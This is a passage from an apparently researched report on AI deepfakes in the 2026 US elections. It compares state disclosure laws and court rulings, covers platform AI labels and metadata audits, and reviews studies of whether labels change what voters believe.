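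The 28 disclosure laws vary a lot. According to a Montana Legislature memo on laws passed in 2024, Oregon and Utah require a notice whenever a campaign uses synthetic media. Indiana requires one only if the fake misrepresents someone without their consent and a reasonable viewer would not notice the alteration. Other states prohibit deceptive deepfakes, but an advertiser accused of breaking the law can escape liability by showing that the ad had a notice.

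Many laws also apply only shortly before an election. The most common period is 90 days, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. (MultiState also classes Oregon's law as a ban, but Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) describes it as a disclosure law.)

### Texas, Minnesota and Florida

Texas and Minnesota have bans, while Florida requires only disclosure, with unusually precise rules about the notice. The table compares section 255.004 of the Texas Election Code, section 609.771 of the Minnesota Statutes and section 106.145 of the Florida Statutes.

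| | Texas (2019) | Minnesota (2023, amended 2024) | Florida (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Video of a real person doing something that did not happen | Realistic video, audio or images of something a person did not say or do, spread without that person's consent | AI content in political ads that appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen |
| Intent required | To deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence an election | To injure a candidate or influence an election, while knowing or recklessly ignoring that the item is a deepfake | To injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue |
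| Period | 30 days before an election | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and from the start of absentee voting before an election | All year |
| Effect of a notice | Does not make the video legal | Does not make the deepfake legal | Satisfies the law |
| Who is liable | Whoever makes the video and has it published | Anyone who spreads the deepfake or agrees to | Whoever paid for, sponsored or approved the ad |
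| Maximum criminal penalty | One year in jail and a $4,000 fine | Usually 90 days and $1,000; five years and $10,000 for a repeat offence within five years | One year in jail and a $1,000 fine |
| Satire | No exemption, but the maker must have meant to deceive | No exemption, but a reasonable person must be able to believe the fake | No exemption |

The Texas ban is severe but narrow. It covers only video, so it does not apply to cloned voices on the telephone. For the general election of 3 November 2026, it applied from 4 October, so it could not have covered the Talarico parodies published in June.

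A notice doesn't protect a Texas advertiser either, although it may help show that the advertiser didn't mean to deceive. Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the state House, published a video attacking her opponent that included deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. According to the Texas Tribune, the narrator said at the end, "This ad is a parody using AI video tools." Prosecutors would have struggled to prove that Wall meant to deceive, particularly because the opponent's lips did not match her words.

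Florida's notice must read, "Created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)." In a television or video ad, it must stay readable throughout and take up at least 4% of the picture's height. That is about an inch on a 55-inch television, but it could be as little as 0.06 inches on a phone held upright, where the picture may be only an inch and a half high. Print ads must carry the notice in bold type of at least 12 points. Audio ads must include a spoken notice lasting at least three seconds, at the beginning or the end.

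Because Florida's law requires an intent to injure a candidate or to deceive voters about a ballot issue, it doesn't cover a campaign that uses AI to flatter its own candidate, for example by inventing a crowd of supporters. Voters dislike the use of AI both to attack opponents and to promote a campaign's own candidate. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, cited by Greenwood, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% objected to using AI to imitate the voice of a campaign's own candidate.

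### Gaps in the newer laws

Louisiana passed two disclosure laws in 2026. One requires a clear AI notice on printed, online and broadcast ads that falsely depict a candidate and urge people to vote for or against someone. An advertiser who omits the notice and either damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters can face up to two years in prison and a $2,000 fine. But this law excludes candidates for federal office, including candidates for Congress, who were the subjects of most of the best-known deepfakes of 2026.

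Louisiana's other law covers campaign calls that use AI to reproduce a public figure's voice. The caller must disclose the use of AI at the start of the call, and the state's board of ethics can impose a civil fine of up to $2,500 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

Maryland's ban took effect on 1 June 2026 and applies all year. It covers realistic fakes made with AI "or other digital tools", in the words of the Kansas Press Association article, so it might cover a video edited without AI, such as the slowed-down Pelosi video. Disclosure laws limited to AI do not. Prosecutors must prove that the person acted knowingly or recklessly to produce materially false information, with an aim such as influencing how someone votes. They must also prove actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. The law doesn't define that harm, and misleading voters about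 a candidate is not automatically enough.

Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) argue in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that legislators should punish specific kinds of deception instead of regulating by technology. They point out that a narrow definition of AI lets a liar evade the law by switching tools, while a broad one could cover ordinary photo editing. They also say that election officials now worry less about fake candidate ads than about fake evidence of fraud. According to the Los Angeles County registrar, people used AI to manipulate public footage of ballot counting in California's June primary. A law written only to protect candidates would not cover such footage if no candidate appears in it.

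The objection to defining AI is weaker against laws that also cover other digital tools. But these broader laws restrict more speech, which makes them harder to defend in court.

Most states exempt news organisations, platforms and obvious satire, according to MultiState. According to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, many laws cover campaigns but not ordinary people who post deepfakes on social media. An older person who sees a deepfake that a cousin posted on Facebook may therefore have no legal right to a notice, even in a state with a disclosure law.

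### Whether advertisers comply

Greenwood reports that the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI ads by 11 October 2026, and that only 27% of them disclosed their use of AI.

The share with a notice was slightly higher in September, at 31% of 164 ads. The two counts imply that only eight or nine of the 56 ads added between them carried one. The Wesleyan Media Project finds some of these ads by searching for AI notices, so labelled ads were probably among the first on its list, and the drop doesn't necessarily mean that advertisers became less honest. The true disclosure rate is probably below 27%, because researchers can easily miss an AI ad that has no notice.

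Advertisers spent more on the ads without notices. In September, these made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending, averaging about $550,000 each, compared with $350,000 for ads with a notice.

Yet the figure of over 70% does not measure the proportion of advertisers who broke the law, because it includes harmless uses of AI that many state laws ignore, ads that ran before the period covered by state law, and ads in states with no law. *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (Higginbotham, 2026) reports that AI ads aired in both states, including in the race for a US Senate seat in Kansas. Georgia had no law either, because a bill that had passed both chambers in some form in 2025 died in January 2026. The undisclosed ads against Senator Ossoff in Georgia therefore broke no state deepfake law.

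A comparison between states with and without a disclosure law would be more informative, but none appears to have been published. AI ads had run in 34 states by mid-October, and only 19 states had no law, so at least 15 of those 34 must have had one.

Individual cases don't show a clear link between disclosure laws and the use of notices. The ads against Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan and Thomas Massie in Kentucky carried notices, and both states have disclosure laws. But Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, released an ad without one despite his state's law. Paxton's ad against Talarico carried a notice, although Texas law doesn't require one. Sponsors may add notices to meet a platform's rules, comply with several states' laws at once or avoid criticism.

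Researchers could do better by sorting the Wesleyan group's 220 ads by state. If the ads were evenly divided between states with and without a law, a difference in disclosure rates of less than about 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the comparison would reveal only a strong effect. They would also have to check which ads each law covered, since an ad about a Senate candidate in Louisiana should be counted as unregulated.

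### Enforcement

The best-documented attempts to enforce these laws in 2026 are complaints and investigations, not penalties. In August, New York Democrats complained to the state's Board of Elections about Blakeman's ads. One, a 43-second video, shows synthetic versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, having an invented conversation as they walk through a park. Goldin (2026) reports in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that small text throughout the video identifies Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor but never mentions AI.

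Jonathan Lockwood posted many AI videos on social media while running in Oregon's Republican primary for Congress. In July, OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, reported that the Secretary of State's Office was examining whether he had broken the 2024 disclosure law, in a test of that law. Lockwood had already lost the primary in May. A fine might deter other candidates, but it would come too late for anyone who saw his videos before voting.

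Michigan's law also faced an early test. AI campaign ads there showed scenes ranging from a fist fight between candidates to a possible attack with a tractor (Hermani, 2026, *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?*). Such scenes are hard to regulate because officials first have to decide whether anyone could believe them.

In many states, a person depicted in a deepfake can sue without waiting for officials to act, according to Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test*. Candidates have a strong reason to sue and usually have a lawyer. But a court has to act within days to make a difference before an election, and American judges are reluctant to order people to stop speaking before a full hearing. A lawsuit also draws attention to the deepfake.

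In Maryland, when someone credibly reports false information about how to vote, election results or voters' rights, the head of the state's election agency must issue a public correction, according to the Kansas Press Association article. The agency head can also ask a court to order the information removed, but not by online services that merely host other people's posts. A correction is quicker than a prosecution and raises fewer free-speech problems, but it still has to reach the people who received the false information. An older voter who got a false instruction by telephone may never look at the election board's website.

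South Korea's system is more forceful. Since January 2024 it has banned election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, even if they carry a disclosure notice, and its election commission can order websites to remove them. Officials acted against several hundred posts before the April 2024 parliamentary election. This shows rapid enforcement is possible, but the number of removals doesn't measure how many people had already seen the posts or how many older voters the ban protected. An American agency with the same powers would almost certainly face a constitutional challenge.

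### What the courts have decided

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and the justices in the majority rejected the idea that a statement loses First Amendment protection merely because it is false. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Most laws fail this test, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling interest, such as protecting elections, and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it.

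In July 2024, Christopher Kohls published a parody video that used a cloned voice to make Kamala Harris, then running for president, appear to mock her own qualifications. California then passed AB 2839, which made people liable for distributing materially deceptive election content and required a notice on satire, and Kohls sued over the law.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He accepted that California had an interest in protecting elections, but found that the state could have used narrower means, such as existing defamation laws or replies from candidates and their supporters. The law also required a notice as large as the largest other text in the video, which would have filled the screen in Kohls's parody.

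The 2024 order left one clause in place. It requires a spoken notice in audio-only messages, and the judge did not consider it too burdensome. Telephone users have the most to gain from such a rule.

The court later blocked AB 2839 permanently. It also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. WashU Law's *Political Media* notes that the AB 2655 ruling relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Both rulings were on appeal in September 2026, according to the abstract of a paper by Feilian Huang and Yujia Liu, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Huang & Liu on the First AI-Saturated Election* (2026).

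Other states have lost in court. A federal court struck down Hawaii's criminal deepfake law, even though the law allowed deepfakes that carried a notice. A judge temporarily stopped Montana from enforcing its law against the people who had challenged it, on the grounds of viewpoint discrimination, which means favouring one side of an argument, for example by punishing fakes that make a candidate look bad but not those that make the candidate look good.

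Minnesota's ban has lasted longer, partly because courts have not ruled on whether it is constitutional. Kohls and a Republican state legislator, Mary Franson, asked a federal judge to block it in 2024. The judge refused in January 2025, and an appeals court agreed that August. The courts found that Kohls was unlikely to be prosecuted, because the law covers only believable fakes and he had labelled his videos as parody. Franson had waited 16 months to sue, which made it hard to argue that she needed urgent protection.

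X Corp., which owns X, filed its own challenge to the Minnesota law in April 2025, and there appears to be no published final ruling. Huang and Liu do not list Minnesota among the states whose laws courts had struck down by September 2026. But the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the first California ruling left the Texas and Minnesota bans "on shaky legal ground" because both states prohibit deepfakes outright.

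Disclosure laws should have a better chance of surviving a court challenge if they apply only to paid political ads and require a notice of reasonable size. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld rules that require political ads to identify their sponsors, applying a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. California still has a disclosure law of this kind, AB 2355, which requires political committees to add the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." It isn't among the laws that Huang and Liu list as blocked.

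Huang and Liu are nevertheless pessimistic about most existing statutes, including disclosure laws. Unlike a sponsor's name, an AI notice describes how the message was made, and courts may see it as forcing speakers to undermine their own message. Huang and Liu also argue that neither watermarks nor detection software can reliably identify AI content on a large scale, so officials will struggle to find violations. They propose placing duties on distributors instead, but accept that this raises its own constitutional problems.

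The technical objection seems weaker for professional campaign ads than for anonymous posts. If an ad names its sponsor, investigators can ask who made it and demand the production records instead of relying on detection software. Anonymous robocalls and posts from abroad are much harder to trace, and a disclosure law will not make their creators label them honestly.

California legislators were trying again in August 2026 to regulate AI in campaigns, according to The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026). A recent ad had shown Governor Gavin Newsom operating a robotic party machine that picked his successor. Few voters would mistake that for real footage, so a new law would have to leave such ads alone to avoid being struck down as AB 2839 was.

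### The federal gaps

No federal law specifically regulates AI in political ads, as the law firm Wiley explains in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, decided in September 2024 not to write a new rule, saying that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whether or not someone uses AI. But the relevant part of that ban covers only candidates and their agents who falsely claim to speak for an opponent or another party, so it does not apply to an independent super PAC that fabricates a scene.

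The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone calls, has done less about television than about robocalls. In 2024 it proposed requiring television and radio stations to ask sponsors whether an ad contained AI-generated content and to announce the answer on air. The proposal had not become a rule by September 2026, when the Wesleyan Media Project noted there was still no federal requirement for an AI notice.

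Under Section 315 of the Communications Act, a broadcaster that sells time to a candidate may not refuse or censor that candidate's ad, even if it is false. The Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that stations are therefore immune from defamation claims over such ads. The rule doesn't protect ads from outside groups. A station could have refused the Senate Leadership Fund's ads about Ossoff, but it would have had to air an ad in which his opponent appeared and made the same claims.

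States have good reason to exempt broadcasters and hold sponsors responsible, because a station could otherwise face a state penalty for airing an ad that federal law forbids it to reject.

Congress could also override the state laws without replacing them. In May 2025, House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from the bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. A year after the House proposal, Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* reported that the administration and some Republicans in Congress were still trying to override state laws.

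### Television viewers and telephone users

State law matters more to older voters than its record online might suggest, because much of what they watch and hear falls outside platform rules. Meta can label a Facebook post, but not an ad on local television or a call to a landline. A disclosure law can require the sponsor to put the notice in the ad itself, so it appears wherever the ad runs.

The position of the notice matters in calls. Louisiana's rule requires it at the beginning, before the imitation can persuade anyone. Florida's rule for audio ads allows it at the end, when some listeners will have hung up. A spoken notice helps people with poor eyesight, though people with poor hearing may miss it.

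These advantages depend on who is making the call. A campaign with a lawyer and a reputation to protect will probably follow a clear rule. Someone willing to falsify caller ID and tell people not to vote has little reason to add an honest notice. New Hampshire enacted its deepfake laws the summer after the Biden robocall, so prosecutors had to rely on older offences. The new laws would make a similar prosecution simpler, but the person answering the phone would still get no warning if the caller left out the notice.

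### Why the effect on voters is unknown

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of a disclosure law on what voters believe or how they vote. Researchers would usually compare states before and after they passed a law, but most states already had one by the time AI ads became common, so there was almost nothing to measure beforehand.

Comparing different states in 2026 is not much better, because a state that passes a law may also have more competitive elections, more AI ads or voters who already know more about deepfakes. The law could also change which ads campaigns make. If some sponsors abandon deepfakes to avoid adding a notice, a study of the remaining ads would miss that benefit to voters.

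Researchers could study disclosure laws in television markets that cross state lines. The Cincinnati market covers parts of Ohio, which has no disclosure law, and parts of Kentucky and Indiana, which have them. Researchers could check whether sponsors in Kentucky races disclosed AI use more often than sponsors in Ohio races on the same stations. But they couldn't easily measure the effect on viewers, because older viewers in Ohio also see the Kentucky ads and any notices they carry.

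## Labels on platforms and advertisements and whether they work

Platform labels can reach material that disclosure laws miss, such as a deepfake that a cousin posts on Facebook. But a label helps only if the platform applies it and the viewer notices it, understands it and gives the fake less weight. Platforms have become better at applying labels, but in *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found them on only a third of the deepfakes that turned up in searches on subjects such as war and Donald Trump. In experiments, labels usually make people aware that AI was involved, but they don't reliably change what people believe.

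### How a platform learns that a post is synthetic

Platforms have three main sources of information about whether material is synthetic: a declaration by the person posting it, any provenance metadata in the file, and their own software, which looks for traces of AI in the picture or sound.

Self-declaration depends on creators' honesty, but it still produces many labels. In an audit of Instagram and TikTok, Rijsbosch and colleagues traced about 40% of the AI labels to the people who had posted the material. Even honest creators may hesitate to label their posts, because studies cited in the audit found that people can engage less with posts labelled as AI.

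Metadata can reveal a fake even if the person posting it doesn't disclose that it was made with AI. Under the main standard, called Content Credentials or C2PA, when an AI tool makes a file, it embeds a signed record of how it did so. A platform can then read the record, check the signature and add a label. The signature shows whether anyone has altered the record, but it doesn't stop anyone from deleting it. A screen recording of a video also lacks the original's record because it is a new file.

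Platforms themselves also remove Content Credentials, which record a file's origin. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post made a clip with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed it contained Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was synthetic, in a description they had to click to see.

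In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own AI-made test posts from four platforms and found that most of the metadata was missing. The invisible watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools look for survived because they are part of the image itself. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into downloaded files.

A deepfake can lose the record of its origin when it moves between platforms. If a neighbour saves a video from X and posts it on Facebook, Facebook may receive a file without that record, even if X had labelled the original.

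Platforms have also failed to read metadata that was still attached. Meta's image generator used a simple tag from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), while Google and OpenAI used C2PA, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026). In March 2026, Instagram appeared to read only the IPTC tag and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's version of C2PA. IPTC recommends that AI companies use both methods.

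Detection software can in principle catch AI-generated files that lack metadata. YouTube said in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) that from May it would automatically label videos in which its systems detected significant photorealistic AI use. Creators who think the system is wrong can remove the label, unless they used YouTube's own AI tools or the file's metadata shows that the video is entirely AI-generated. This lets people who post real footage correct false alarms, but it also lets dishonest creators remove correct labels.

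Viewers can't easily check for themselves whether content is AI-generated. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked for public detectors from 13 AI companies. It found detectors for six and fooled all but one of the detectors.

### How often labels appear

Indicator ran one of the first large audits of AI labels on platforms in autumn 2025. It published 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material made with their own tools.

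The rates have risen since then. The table compares a second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, with the later test by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
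| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The columns are not strictly comparable. Indicator posted more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues used only 17 files from ten tools, all showing a person walking down a street, and YouTube's figure is based on eight uploads. But Instagram's rise is too large to be a sampling accident. In September it labelled the Google and OpenAI files, which suggests it had begun to read C2PA metadata.

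Both tests were easy, because most of the files still contained their metadata and nobody had tried to hide anything. The same September paper includes a harder test. The researchers collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and examined 500 closely. Four hundred of those 500 came from searches for subjects with a risk of public harm, such as elections and floods. They identified 43 deepfakes among the 400, and only 14 of the 43 carried a platform label.

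Because the sample contained so few deepfakes, the true rate for posts of this kind could plausibly be from about 20% to 48%. The researchers defined "deepfake" broadly to include realistic invented people and events as well as real politicians. They counted a post only if they could see clear signs of fakery, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

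None of these three audits included Facebook, the platform older Americans favour. The Washington Post tested it, but with only one video. Instagram's progress may carry over to Facebook, since Meta owns both, but an audit would have to confirm that.

Meta tightened its rules on 2 December 2026, a month after the midterms. Facebook will stop recommending unlabelled realistic AI material if Meta detects it, according to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026). Creators can regain their reach by adding a label or winning an appeal, and repeat offenders face restrictions on their whole profile or page. Instagram made the same change, and its rule now covers photorealistic images, according to *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026). Meta had previously required labels only for video and audio.

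The new penalty gives honest but careless creators a good reason to add a label. It does less to stop people who intend to deceive, because Meta must detect a fake before it can penalize it, and Sunnetci notes that Instagram admits its systems can't identify every AI post. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, also questions whether Meta will enforce the rule effectively. The penalty applies to recommendations, so it may not stop an older user from seeing a fake that a friend shared directly.

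### Rules for political ads

Platforms have separate rules for paid political ads, and they differ widely.

Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires advertisers to declare realistic images, video or audio that they made or edited with another company's generative AI. This applies if the material shows a real person doing or saying something they didn't, a realistic person who doesn't exist, or a realistic event that didn't happen. Meta says it will reject an ad if it finds that the advertiser didn't make a required declaration.

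An earlier version of this rule covered anything "digitally created or altered". As worded, it would have applied to a political ad containing the doctored Pelosi video, which involved no AI, but the current version would not.

Since June 2026 Meta has also used software to detect AI in ads. If the software detects it, an "AI Info" label appears in a panel that viewers open through the three-dot menu. If the advertiser declares AI use, Meta (2026) promises to add information to the ad itself and to its public archive. An advertiser who does not declare AI use, and whose ad is not rejected, may therefore get a less visible label than one who does. The fraudsters who targeted over-65s with a fake Trump had no reason to declare their use of AI.

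Google puts the notice where people are more likely to see it. Under its *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024), election advertisers must tick a box if an ad contains synthetic or altered material that misrepresents real or realistic people or events. Google then generates a notice inside the ad for several formats, including video ads on television screens. For other formats, advertisers must add a conspicuous notice themselves. Google's *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) kept this duty in place for the midterms, so the system still relies on advertisers to tick the box.

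X's *Political Content* policy bans false or misleading political ads, including false information about how to vote, but does not mention AI. It makes advertisers responsible for following any disclosure law and lets campaigns choose their audience by age. TikTok's *Politics, Governments, and Elections* prohibits political figures and organisations from advertising, so fakes on TikTok have to spread as ordinary posts.

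| Platform | Paid political ads allowed in the US? | Must the advertiser disclose AI? | Where the notice appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Yes | Yes, for realistic material made or edited with another company's AI | On the ad if the advertiser declares it; behind the three-dot menu if Meta detects it |
| Google and YouTube | Yes | Yes, for misleading depictions of real or realistic people or events | Inside the ad, added by Google or the advertiser |
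| X | Yes | Only if the law requires it | Depends on the law |
| TikTok | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Two of Meta's other rules may protect older voters more than its labels do. Meta bans US ads that discourage people from voting, so a paid Facebook version of the New Hampshire robocall would have broken its rules even with a label. It also blocks new political ads in the last week of a US campaign, when there is little time to rebut them. But an ad that has appeared at least once before the deadline can keep running, so a campaign that plans ahead can still show a deepfake until election day.

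The only undisclosed AI content that X penalises in ordinary posts is video of armed conflict. In March 2026 it began suspending users who post such videos from its revenue-sharing programme, according to 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* (2026). The rule doesn't cover elections, and offenders can keep posting.

### Whether people notice labels

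Some AI labels are easy to miss. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of AI labels on Instagram and 82% on YouTube were directly visible. The rest were in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. TikTok and X showed all their labels directly.

YouTube said in May 2026 that it was making labels on realistic AI material more prominent. On Shorts, its brief vertical videos, the label now appears over the picture. On longer videos it sits just below the player, where someone watching full screen probably won't see it. An older viewer watching on a television may therefore miss it, though Google's notices on election ads do appear on television screens.

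Some AI tools put a visible mark on what they make, but viewers have to know what the mark means. In the September sample, 31 AI-made or computer-rendered posts had such a mark or a written notice in the picture. On 14 of them, the only label was a small symbol in the corner for Gemini, Google's AI system. People who have never heard of Gemini would learn nothing from it.

Facebook and Instagram users rarely interact with AI labels. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that "AI info" labels appeared on Facebook users' screens more than 380 billion times over 29 days in October 2024. Users clicked on a label or took some other action about 26 million times, or roughly once for every 15,000 appearances. On Instagram the rate was about once for every 17,000.

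These figures show that almost nobody opens a label to find out more. Very few viewers are therefore likely to find important information that a platform puts behind a tap, as Meta does with AI it detects in political ads. The figures don't measure how many people noticed the labels, because someone can read "AI info" and scroll on without tapping it.

Meta doesn't break the figures down by age. Small labels on phones may be a particular problem for older people, who did worst on phones in Kim and Kim's portrait test, but that test measured whether people could spot AI images without a label. To show which designs work for both older and younger viewers, an eye-tracking or recall test would have to compare the two groups and vary a label's size, position and time on screen. Time on screen matters most on television, where viewers can't easily go back to read a notice that has disappeared.

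### Whether people understand labels

Meta began using its first label, "Made with AI", in May 2024. It soon found that the label was appearing on material with only minor AI edits, which surprised the people who had posted it. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* describes how Meta then changed the wording to "AI info". The new wording is less likely to be wrong but is vaguer, because it can mean either that AI invented an entire speech or that somebody used AI to tidy up a photograph.

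In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that readers took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had done all the work. The label may therefore mislead people when it appears on a genuine photograph with a small edit.

People also trust labels that are wrong. *It Works When It Works* reports two online experiments with political images. A label made participants think that humans had played less of a part in creating an image, whether or not AI had made it. Labels therefore communicate their basic message, but mistakenly labelling a real photograph of a politician could persuade people that the photograph was synthetic, which would help a politician who wanted to deny it.

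### Whether labels change beliefs

A label can describe how an image was made or warn that the image may mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Both kinds of label reduced belief in the posts' claims compared with no label, but labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the posts.

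In the experiments in *It Works When It Works*, labels changed what people thought about an image's origin but had no effect on how true they thought it was or whether they intended to engage with it.

The two results may differ because an image's origin is only loosely related to whether a claim is true. A campaign might use an AI image to illustrate a flood that really happened, or a genuine photograph to illustrate one that didn't. Viewers who see a "Made with AI" label still have to judge for themselves whether the claim is true. A warning such as "this may mislead" is more useful, but someone first has to decide that the post is misleading. Making that decision is slower and more expensive than reading metadata, and it exposes the platform to accusations of political bias.

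Labeling written arguments as AI-generated doesn't seem to make them less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. According to the 2025 preprint, the topics were geoengineering, importing drugs, paying college athletes and the liability of social media companies. Some participants saw a label saying that an AI had written the message, some saw one saying that a human expert had, and others saw no label.

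*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises a study in which political messages moved participants' views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labelling the messages as AI-generated made no difference to this effect, though most participants believed the labels. The pattern was similar across age groups.

This doesn't show that labels are useless against deepfakes. A good argument for paying college athletes is just as good if an AI wrote it, so readers had no particular reason to discount it. But a video of a senator taking a bribe is evidence only if it is real, so viewers who learn that it is synthetic have good reason to discount it.

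Yet even then, people don't always discount a fake completely. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed participants deepfakes in which a person appeared to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. Participants who had read and believed a warning that the video was fake still tended to let the confession influence their judgement of the person. This fits the Pelosi and Buma experiment, in which a correction didn't repair the politician's reputation.

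A label can also change how voters see an ad's sponsor. Researchers at New York University found that AI disclaimers on political ads lowered people's opinion of the candidate who ran them. This could deter campaigns from making deepfakes, which would protect even voters who never notice a label. But it could also encourage campaigns to hide their use of AI, or to leave deepfakes to outside groups that voters don't recognize. A lower opinion of the sponsor also doesn't necessarily help the candidate shown in the deepfake, because voters can think less of both.

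The main results from Wittenberg and colleagues, and from Altay and Gilardi, combine participants of all ages. Gallegos and colleagues do report a result by age, but it concerns text, so it is weak evidence about how a 70-year-old would respond to a label on a video. If older voters are at risk because they don't know about deepfakes, a clear label could help them more than it helps the young, who are less likely to need the information. A label should help older voters less if they share fakes out of party loyalty.

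### Side effects

AI labels can make people doubt things that are true. Altay and Gilardi tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, regardless of whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. Labelling a headline "false" had an effect about three times as large.

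In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change in response bias than an improvement in discernment. A label like this makes an older voter who already tends to doubt headlines more suspicious, but no better at telling true ones from false ones. It could still help if most labelled posts are false, because rejecting them would then usually be right.

The Debrief describes a study of more than 400 people in which an AI label made false science posts more credible and reduced trust in accurate ones. The study was fairly small, and science posts don't provoke the same loyalties as political ones, so it is more a reason to test labels before relying on them than evidence that political labels backfire.

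Labels can also make unlabeled posts more believable, because people who are used to seeing labels on AI material may take the absence of one as a sign that a video is real. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* points out that platforms can't label everything, and Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labels increased belief in misleading AI material that was unlabeled.

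Whether labels do more good than harm then depends on how many deepfakes the platform catches. Let L be the share of deepfakes with a label, a the fall in belief that a label causes, and b the rise in belief in each deepfake without one. Assume that all the deepfakes get equal numbers of views. Labels reduce the total number of false beliefs only if

L × a > (1 − L) × b

Suppose a label makes people 20 percentage points less likely to believe a deepfake, and a missing label makes them 10 points more likely to believe one. If platforms label 33% of deepfakes, as in the September audit, the labels prevent 6.6 false beliefs for every 100 viewings, but the other 67 viewings add 6.7, which cancels out the benefit. If platforms label 61%, the overall rate in the September upload test, the labels prevent 12.2 false beliefs and the missing labels add 3.9.

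The values of a and b here are invented, but the calculation shows why partial labelling is risky. It also leaves out differences between fakes. Unlabelled fakes are likely to be the most dangerous, because people who mean to deceive are the most likely to strip out the metadata. An older person who has learned to look for "AI info" could then be worse off when faced with the most dangerous fakes.

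### Crowd-written notes

Unlike an AI label, a note written by users can explain what is wrong with a post. A note on Paxton's Genesis ad could quote what James Talarico actually said. Notes can also correct misleading edits made without AI.

In the United States, Meta has replaced outside fact-checkers with Community Notes. According to Meta, contributors must be over 18 and have an account in good standing that is more than six months old. They choose which posts to write about and rate one another's notes. Meta publishes a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other approve of it.

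This rule makes it harder for one party's supporters to use notes to attack the other party. But it could also block accurate notes, because Republicans and Democrats may be least likely to agree about the most partisan fakes. Older voters, who have a stronger partisan bias, may also most need help with those fakes. Republicans and Democrats should agree more easily on plain facts, such as when the polls close.

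Some evidence suggests that volunteers notice AI material that its creators don't disclose. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an analysis of five years of posts on X to which volunteers had added notes. About 11% of the notes referred to AI-generated material, while only 1% of the posts mentioned AI in their captions. The analysis covered only posts with notes, so it can't show how many AI fakes never got one. Volunteers also can't write a note about a forgery they don't recognise.

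Meta's description of the system gives no figures for how many notes it publishes or how quickly they appear. Speed is critical when correcting false voting instructions. Notes also appear only on public posts, so they can't correct a video that a relative sends an older voter in a private message.

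## Training, advice and help from other people

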